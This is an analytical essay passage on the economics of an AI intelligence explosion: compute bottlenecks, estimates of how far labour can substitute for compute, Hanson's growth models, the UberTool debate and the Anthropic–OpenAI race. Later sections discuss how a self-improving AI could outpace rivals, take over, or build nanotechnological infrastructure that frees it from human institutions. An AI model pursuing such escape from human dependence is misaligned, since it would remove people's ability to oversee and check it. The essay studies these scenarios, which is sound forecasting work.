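They argued mainly that companies complain about the shortage and cost of good researchers, not about how long experiments take. It would be a strange coincidence if science was short of researchers and had also just reached the maximum speed of experiments. If the world had twice as many scientists, some of them would surely find faster ways to experiment.

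This is a good reason to think experiments could go faster, but it does not show how much faster. A sensible laboratory divides its budget so that an extra dollar yields roughly the same benefit whether spent on staff or equipment. Researchers can therefore be scarce today even if experiments would become the bottleneck once AI supplied a thousand times as many researchers.

Amdahl's law applies here too. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times as fast only halves the total time, unless the AI also shortens the experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledged that their scenario of a thousand years of science in one year assumed that physical experiments would not slow the research much.

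Their answer to the problem of complex software was weaker. They wrote that an AI that could not improve its own code could still run it on faster hardware. But developing faster chips requires laboratories and factories, so this approach also faces the problem of slow experiments.

### Experiments that need only a computer

An AI can improve itself without knowing how cells age. It can test a new training method by writing the program, running it and reading the result as soon as the computer finishes. Most of Kelly's examples therefore show limits on how quickly a very intelligent AI could advance medicine or physics, but they show little about how quickly it could become more intelligent.

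*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible acceleration in "narrow" abilities, such as programming and mathematics, while messier fields advance slowly. Forethought is more optimistic that progress would spread to the messier fields. If an AI working inside a data centre invents a way to learn from much less data, the method will very likely work on real-world tasks too. The AI would then need fewer slow experiments, though still some.

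However, software experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to training the final models. If the number of chips stays fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share them. They would also need chips to run on. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that AI used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

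### What a thousand times more researchers would add

How much this matters depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. Economists often describe such cases with the formula

Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here Y is research output, K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The number ρ measures how easily labour and computing can replace each other. (Forethought's *r*, the measure of returns to software research, is a different quantity.) Choose the units so that K, L and Y all equal 1 today, then keep K at 1 and raise L to 1,000. If ρ is −1,

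Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2.

A thousand times the labour thus only doubles the output. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into the square root of K × L, and output rises about 32-fold. The table also gives σ, the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ):

| ρ | σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
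| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 330 | No limit |

If ρ is below 0, labour and computing are complements, and the amount of computing caps progress however many researchers there are. If ρ is above 0, they are substitutes and there is no cap.

The two weights of 0.5 also matter. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), consider a case where ρ is 0 and computing has a weight of about two-thirds. Multiplying labour by a thousand then raises output only tenfold. In their calculation, this cuts the returns to extra labour to about a third, which puts them below the level of 1 needed for software progress to accelerate. Limited computing can therefore prevent an explosion even if it does not impose a hard ceiling.

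### Forethought's case that the ceiling is high

Nobody had measured ρ for AI research when the argument began, so sceptics borrowed figures from other industries. Researchers at Epoch cited an estimate that σ is 0.7 in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, unlimited labour would make it only about six times as fast.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt the comparison. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many factors of ten. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast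 if every researcher were as good as the best employee. Over longer periods, companies also find new methods that make better use of a plentiful input, which moves ρ closer to 0.

Another reason is that researchers need computing only to run experiments, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. There is good evidence that progress does not strictly require experiments close in size to the largest models, though a sceptic can argue that only those matter. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer of these large experiments than it could ten years earlier, yet progress did not slow down.

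Forethought also thinks a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible, because an unlimited number of AI researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and speed up every part of the software. This is mostly a judgement, and a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

Its best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. At those values, limited computing power would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later. It gives a 10–40% chance that software progress alone could, within a year, improve training as much as a 100,000-fold increase in computing power would.

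### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of computing and the amount of computing used for research.

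The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing. When computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy more of it per employee, and much more if computing can easily replace labour. If the price of computing falls by 1% relative to wages and computing per employee rises by 2%, σ is 2.

They got two opposite results:

| What researchers need | Estimated σ | Standard error |
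|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

If the first estimate is right, labour can easily replace computing, and an intelligence explosion on existing chips is plausible. The second estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

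An invented example shows how the same history can support both. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies buy 380 times as much per employee. Measured in total computing, σ is 2.58. Suppose the largest training runs also become 1,000 times as big. An experiment of that size now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the number a company can run per employee falls to 38% of its earlier level. Measured in large experiments, σ is about 0.2, because the number of experiments fell only modestly compared with the hundredfold rise in their price.

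Neither estimate is very reliable. If computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The second estimate has a more basic problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing and assumed it was always one-third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so it is not surprising that the number hardly responds to price. The ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs.

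The headcounts include staff who do no research, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and similar sources. When the two economists calculated computing prices differently, their first estimate of σ fell to 0.89. A σ below 1 implies a ceiling, which in the formula with equal weights would be about 325 times today's speed. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1, which would mean no ceiling.

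### Why the question is hard to settle

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call those findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing, possibly using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

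Such small changes would probably reveal little about ρ, judging by the formula. Doubling labour alone raises output by 33% if ρ is −1, 40% if it is −0.2 and 41% if it is 0. A manager could hardly tell these results apart, but a thousand times the labour would multiply output by 2, 10 or 32 respectively. Useful tests would have to change the amount of labour far more, which AI agents may make affordable.

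Another kind of evidence would be whether discoveries made with small models also help large ones. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch, calls this a key crux. If a company can learn what it needs from models a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand experiments with the computing power needed for one large experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis in which better algorithms made the first stage of training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Small experiments may therefore miss many of the gains. But researchers may also have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models, and they might look for different methods if computing power stopped growing.

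Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop without settling the value of σ. They measured ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, progress would accelerate without more staff or computing if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive, after scores had risen about 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold and probably an overestimate, because people tend to overstate such gains and labour is only part of research.

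This suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026. But 9% is an average, and the gains seem to be growing. If the last four of those points had doubled productivity, for example, each would have raised it by about 19%. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is consistent with growing gains, but the company's computing power was also increasing, so we can't infer from the finding what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

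Many models of an intelligence explosion still leave out shortages of computing power for experiments and training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, analyses when AI can replace human researchers but leaves these shortages to future work.

### The time needed to train each new model

Training takes time even when a developer has enough chips. If every new model needs a 90-day run, an AI can produce only about four generations a year, however quickly it finds improvements. Forethought points out that more efficient algorithms could gradually shorten both training runs and experiments.

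Suppose that each generation makes training four times as efficient. The developer could use a factor of two to make the next model more powerful and the other factor of two to finish sooner. If the first run took 90 days, the next would take 45, the one after that 22.5, and so on, and any number of runs would fit into 180 days. If the developer instead used the whole gain for more powerful models, every run would take 90 days.

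Training runs could not keep getting shorter forever. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so extra chips help only up to a point. But developers can improve an existing model without waiting for the next full run, by giving it better tools or a short period of extra training.

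## Whether one machine or the whole economy does the improving

An AI company buys its chips and electricity from other companies, and gets much of its money from investors and customers. A second objection, which Max More raised in Hanson's 1998 symposium, is that even if a human-level AI quickly became superhuman, it would still have to work through people, institutions and markets, which change slowly.

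### More's surge

More wrote that computer scientists find it easier than economists do to imagine a world transformed overnight. A superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, corporations and other machines. It might think of new products very quickly, but somebody would still have to build factories and reorganise companies to make them. He expected it to become part of the economy and speed everything up a little, while mostly working at the pace of the slower organisations around it.

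His example was the computer. Businesses had used computers for decades, but he saw signs of higher productivity only in the few years before 1998, as companies redesigned their work around them. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

The size of the surge would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. According to More, one or a few would not speed up the economy much. This part of his argument is weak because people can copy software. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson guessed that the first machine with a human-level mind might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands. Unless chips were scarce, people would therefore soon copy the first superintelligence.

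Hanson also expected machines to change the institutions. The slow organisations More described are slow partly because people run them. If fast machine minds held the important positions in a company, it could make decisions much sooner, and Hanson thought slow human committees and regulators would lose influence.

Hal Finney suggested on the Extropians list that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people rushing ahead while others held back. Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that the speed at which people absorb change has long limited growth.

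AI in 2026 fits More's description fairly well. Four years after the launch of ChatGPT, about a quarter of American businesses already use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of employees use it daily. But profits have followed slowly. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

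In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position close to More's. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. Much of the work in an ordinary company is open-ended, which may partly explain why profits have changed so little.

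However, slow adoption does not necessarily slow the improvement of AI itself. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around a new model, but the company that made the model can use it for programming the same day. Among computing and publishing firms, the share using AI is already above 60%. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, though they do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. More's objection is therefore stronger as a forecast of what happens to the world than as a reason to expect slow self-improvement.

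The two are still connected through investment, as Hall described in a 2016 comment on a blog post about Hanson's views. Once AI starts to work, people notice and invest, which produces better AI and attracts more investment. He compared it to aviation, which went from almost no funding before 1910 to scheduled international flights by the end of the 1920s. Here too, improvement leads to more improvement, but the loop runs through the whole economy, so disappointing profits could slow it.

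### One jump in output, or faster growth

Hanson objected in the symposium that if people or machines think faster, some kinds of production become cheaper and the world's output jumps once, but output does not necessarily grow any faster afterwards.

Suppose that output is 100 and grows by 3% a year. The second column of figures shows what happens if faster thinking raises output by 20% at once, and the third what happens if it doubles the growth rate instead:

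| Years later | No change | One jump of 20% | Growth of 6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| 10 | 134 | 161 | 179 |
| 20 | 181 | 217 | 321 |
| 50 | 438 | 526 | 1,842 |

The jump makes the economy 20% larger forever, which puts it about six years ahead of where it would have been. After fifty years, faster growth has made it more than four times as large.

In a message headed *Singularity* on 7 September 1998, Hanson argued that there was no simple historical link between thinking speed and growth. Progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, though the speed of the human brain did not change. Computers became enormously faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might so far have supplied too little of the world's thinking to matter. On current trends, he expected them to supply most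 of it within a few decades.

Finney was right that a small part of the total cannot show what a large part would do. Also, the argument about jumps works only if the improvements stop or become much smaller. A single 20% improvement is a jump, but an AI that keeps getting better would produce a series of them. A 20% improvement every year, on top of ordinary growth of 3%, gives a growth rate of about 24%.

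Another reason Hanson expected smooth growth was that no single invention matters very much to the economy as a whole. A tractor has thousands of parts, and a much better version of one part makes the tractor only slightly better. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that most innovations are small and come from the people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. The world economy has more parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve the most smoothly. Economic data from 1950 to 2003 support him, since growth was fairly steady and no particular technology visibly changed it.

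But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Hanson concluded that a technology able to replace most human work could change the growth rate, and he had been estimating the size of that change since the 1990s.

### Hanson's forecast of very rapid growth

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson asked what it would take for the economy to grow as fast as computing power, which had doubled every two years for half a century. Over the last few centuries, total consumption had doubled about every 23 years, because population had doubled roughly every 70 years and consumption per person every 35.

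Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gave one answer. He started from a standard model of economic growth and added machines that can do human jobs. In simplified notation, its growth rate is

g = (a + w × h + c × p) / (1 − k − c).

Here a is the growth of general technology, h is the growth of the human population and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The other letters measure how much each input matters to production: w for human labour, c for computers and k for all other capital.

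Hanson assumed that a is 1% a year, h is 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years, which makes p about 35%. Before machines can replace people, w is 0.25, c is 0.02 and k is 0.5. Growth is then 4.3% a year, and the economy doubles every 16 years. When machines can do every job, the weight of human labour shifts entirely to computers, so w falls to 0 and c rises to 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

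Growth rises so much because most workers are now computers, which get cheaper much faster than anything else in the economy. The economy can also build as many of them as it needs, whereas human workers take about twenty years to raise and educate.

Neither reason requires a machine to be more intelligent than a person or to redesign itself. The result is also fairly robust. If customers insist on people for some services, so that w falls only to 0.05, the economy still doubles every 27 months.

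These assumptions were deliberately cautious, because technology in this version improves at a fixed rate. Hanson also tried a version in which people get better at making things by making more of them. When w fell from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time dropped from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, when machines had taken over only 4% of the weight of human labour, there was no steady growth rate and growth kept accelerating. Hanson did not rely on this version, but it produces the same kind of runaway growth as Yudkowsky's theory, spread over a whole economy.

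His second method was to look for a pattern in the past. He divided human history into eras of roughly steady growth, and used population to measure growth in the first:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times as fast |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times as fast |

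He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if the next transition brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every week to every month. His own table of eras gives somewhat longer doubling times, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double annually within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a millionfold within two more years.

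He therefore predicted fast change, but rejected the idea that a single machine would produce it. A millionfold increase in two years is faster than almost anything people mean by a soft takeoff.

The pattern is weak evidence because it consists of only two transitions, and nobody measured output in the Stone Age. In one of Hanson's 1998 projections, the median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. World output was still growing by about 3% a year in 2025, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Hanson had said the uncertainty was large, so this does not refute the idea of growth eras, but it gives no support to his method for dating the next one.

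When the two men returned to the subject in 2008, Yudkowsky had a different complaint, that the model contained plenty of cheap artificial workers but none that thought faster than people. Hanson replied that a simple model should combine the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed into one quantity of labour. Yudkowsky answered that a hundred times as many people achieve much less than the original group would by working a hundred times as long. He was right about research in which each step depends on the one before, so a model with one quantity of labour probably understates the effect of very fast minds.

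### The firm that keeps its tools to itself

The dispute over where growth happens had begun by 1998, when Hanson asked Yudkowsky to defend "explosive growth", which Hanson defined as sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky, who was thinking about a single AI that might soon not need the rest of the world, dismissed the definition. He also objected to the suggestion that he was alone in his view, naming the roboticist Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler among those who agreed with him.

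Ten years later, in a post of 12 November 2008 reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson put the question better by imagining a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions of dollars improving them, sell a few minor patents and keep the important improvements for its own staff. It expects that its costs will eventually be so low that it can enter most industries and dominate them. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

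Cycles of self-improvement are common. Machine tools, for instance, are used to make better machine tools. But most such cycles soon end, and Hanson thought only three in human history had permanently changed the growth of the world economy.

The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people think, including tools for making better tools. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Although Engelbart saw what computers could do long before almost anyone else, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up.

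Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even after visiting the future and seeing a modern computer. Engelbart's team had the big ideas, but good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why anyone who finds UberTool implausible should believe that a small team could build an AI that improves itself and takes over the world.

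Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have done it, but for a different reason. Engelbart's tools helped with the visible parts of work, such as moving text around, but not with the hidden work of having good ideas. If the typewriter accounts for only a tenth as much of the difficulty of writing as Engelbart supposed, an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%. In Yudkowsky's terms, k was far below 1.

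He also pointed out that a small company gets nearly all of its progress from outside. If UberTool produces 1% of the progress it uses and makes its own staff 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%. In general, if a company produces a share s of its own progress and becomes m times as fast at producing it, its progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − s) + s × m.

UberTool produces 1% of its own progress (s = 0.01) and becomes 1.5 times as fast (m = 1.5), so the factor is 1.005. If a company produced half of its own progress and became ten times as fast, the factor would be 5.5. Yudkowsky thought an AI could raise both numbers by taking over the thinking that UberTool had to leave to the outside world.

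Today's leading AI companies are much closer to UberTool than Engelbart was. They use their own models to write the code for the next ones, and they do a large part of the relevant research themselves. But they rely on others for progress in chip manufacturing, and they depart from Hanson's plan by selling the tool. A rival's engineers can usually pay to use a new model soon after its release.

Hanson repeated his case in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes the passage. In the scenario Hanson describes, a small team finds a powerful new design for an AI, keeps it secret, and within days to months becomes better than the rest of the world at innovation or theft. Hanson thought this looked "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot" and gave fifteen reasons against it in a single paragraph. Two of them were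 that the overall design of a program had made only a modest difference to its performance in sixty years of AI research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited supported him less strongly than the paragraph suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed.

The following year, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its importance counts against Hanson's claim about designs. But Google published it, and its competitors were soon building models of the same kind, whereas the comic-book plot requires an important discovery to stay inside one company.

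### What leaks out and what can be traded

Four days after introducing UberTool, Hanson listed the factors that decide how far ahead the best competitor in an industry gets. The lead is larger if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It is smaller if competitors buy parts from each other, share standards, or learn about each other's work through what he called "info leaks".

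Hanson thought these factors explained why the first form of life on Earth apparently eliminated every other form, whereas farming and industry spread to many groups of people. He attributed this difference mainly to information having become much easier to copy.

Yudkowsky accepted the list and added another factor, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. But he thought AIs would find it very hard to trade improvements. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it. Their thoughts about the apple are then in different languages, even if both run the same code. If different teams designed them, one AI's new way of thinking may be useless to the other. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code.

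This problem is much smaller inside a single AI. Yudkowsky described the brain as an economy whose specialised parts pass their products along something like a production line, with human abilities as the final products. He thought that an AI able to do only biological research would be like a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He therefore expected one general system whose parts all benefited from each improvement, and doubted Hanson's picture of many specialised AIs trading with one another.

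Hanson replied that every new technology begins with a confusing variety of designs and then settles on a few. For example, some early cars ran on steam and others on petrol. Once a standard exists, companies that follow it can share improvements, and the others usually fall behind. He also insisted that a good design would be useless without an enormous amount of content, and that an AI would have to inherit much of it from people.

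Yudkowsky was right that the most capable AIs would be general. A single language model can write programs, translate and discuss biology, and has replaced many specialised programs. But he was wrong about whether AI developers would trade what their programs had learned. In 2008 he observed that people writing a new AI program hardly ever started from knowledge another program had learned. Now they usually do, by building on a model somebody else has trained. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, which passes on some of the other model's abilities even if the two have nothing in common internally. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge and that AI would need a huge amount of human knowledge, though he expected people to enter much of it by hand.

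The gap between the leading companies is a partial test of this dispute. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 5 points above the previous record, held by an OpenAI model (*The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*). At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, that lead is roughly four months of progress. Eight days later, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it.

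The two companies have also made similar discoveries. In a joint statement on cryptography in December 2026, they announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the Internet. So far this looks like what Hanson expected, at least among the leaders. But public scores cannot show how far ahead a company is with its unreleased models.

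A short lead may also become more valuable if progress speeds up. Suppose a rival is always four months behind. The leader is about 1.26 times as capable if ability doubles every year, 16 times if it doubles every month, and more than 170,000 times if it doubles every week. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 with a story about simulated people who think ten thousand times as fast as we do. A lead of fifty minutes would give them almost a year of extra research. He concluded that races become less stable as competitors do more of their own development internally.

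The calculation assumes that the rival's delay stays the same. A rival that also has AIs to help it may catch up sooner, and a model that anyone can buy speeds up research at both companies. METR's assessment gives some reason to watch the gap, because its lower figure for all developers together suggests that Anthropic may be speeding up more than the field as a whole. Anthropic also removed evidence from the published report, which suggests that it considers some of its methods worth keeping secret.

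Hanson worried that if powerful groups believed the winner of a technology race would take everything, they would refuse to share and would prepare for conflict, which could make the belief come true. Yudkowsky answered that how much depends on winning varies with the technology. With one kind, nobody gets far ahead even without sharing. With a second, sharing prevents anyone from dominating. With a third, in which he included AI, one competitor could take over even if everyone had shared up to that point. The close race between Anthropic and OpenAI fits either of the first two kinds better than the third, but Yudkowsky's prediction was about an AI that can do AI research without people, and no company has one yet.

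### Nanotechnology as a way around the economy

A company that is far ahead in software still depends on its hardware suppliers. Yudkowsky answered in 1998 that the AI would soon build its own hardware. In his reply to the symposium, he predicted that an AI's sudden rise would carry it to a level "sufficient for rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology. If molecular machines could turn ordinary materials and sunlight into more machines, including computers, the AI would not have to raise money, order parts or persuade anyone to reorganise a company.

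More had already allowed for this, writing that physical changes would take time "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appear before the superintelligence". He and Yudkowsky disagreed about the order of events. Yudkowsky thought the superintelligence could come first and then develop nanotechnology so quickly that the order would hardly matter. On the list, he described nanotechnology as one of "several sharp spikes" that would break any trend based on the existing economy.

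When Hanson asked for reasons to prefer a model with explosive growth, Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Professional intuitions* that no simple model was any good. He said that anyone who wanted to know what nanotechnology could do should ask Drexler or get a job at Zyvex, a company trying to build it, and "not extrapolate from the rise of agriculture". Engineers do know more about molecular machines than economic historians do, but an engineer can calculate how fast a finished machine would run without knowing how long it will take to develop.

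Hanson doubted that nanotechnology would matter so much to the economy. In IEEE Spectrum, he pointed out that manufacturing makes up less than 10% of American output, and that nanotechnology would mostly lower manufacturers' capital costs. Even if all manufacturing became free, freeing its resources would let other industries grow by only about 11%. This is a fair reply to people who expect nanotechnology by itself to cause an economic explosion, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky. His AI would use nanotechnology mainly to make computers for itself, and these could do the human work that makes up most of the economy.

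Hanson made a stronger objection in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", where he argued that people who think about the future expect far too much self-sufficiency. They imagine space colonies, factories and AIs that make everything they need, like small tribes, although modern wealth depends on worldwide trade. Besides controlling atoms, a nanotechnological factory of the kind Drexler described would have to manage quality control, waste and errors without human help. Hanson thought this would require AI far beyond what existed at the time.

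A superintelligence might supply that AI, so the objection does not refute Yudkowsky. But it shows how complete the factory has to be. If the factory can make 99% of its own parts but needs one bought computer chip for each copy of itself, the factories can multiply only as fast as somebody delivers chips.

Yudkowsky made the same point in 2008, in his part of his book with Hanson. He wrote that self-replication comes in degrees, and that countries might reach it gradually, at about the same time. He also found that Drexler's technical book on the subject made one careless assumption, that a broken part always fails at once, visibly and without damaging anything else. Programmers control every bit in a computer and still spend enormous effort finding errors. He expected designing useful things to be harder than manufacturing them.

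Yudkowsky's reply to More assumes that the AI can design a working factory with few experiments, that people or existing machines will build the first one, that the factory will then need almost nothing from outside, and that nobody will interfere in the meantime. Nobody has built such a factory. In 2008 Yudkowsky classed nanotechnology without AI among the cases where sharing could prevent any one competitor from dominating. By then, his case for a local takeoff therefore depended mainly on what an AI could do with its own software.
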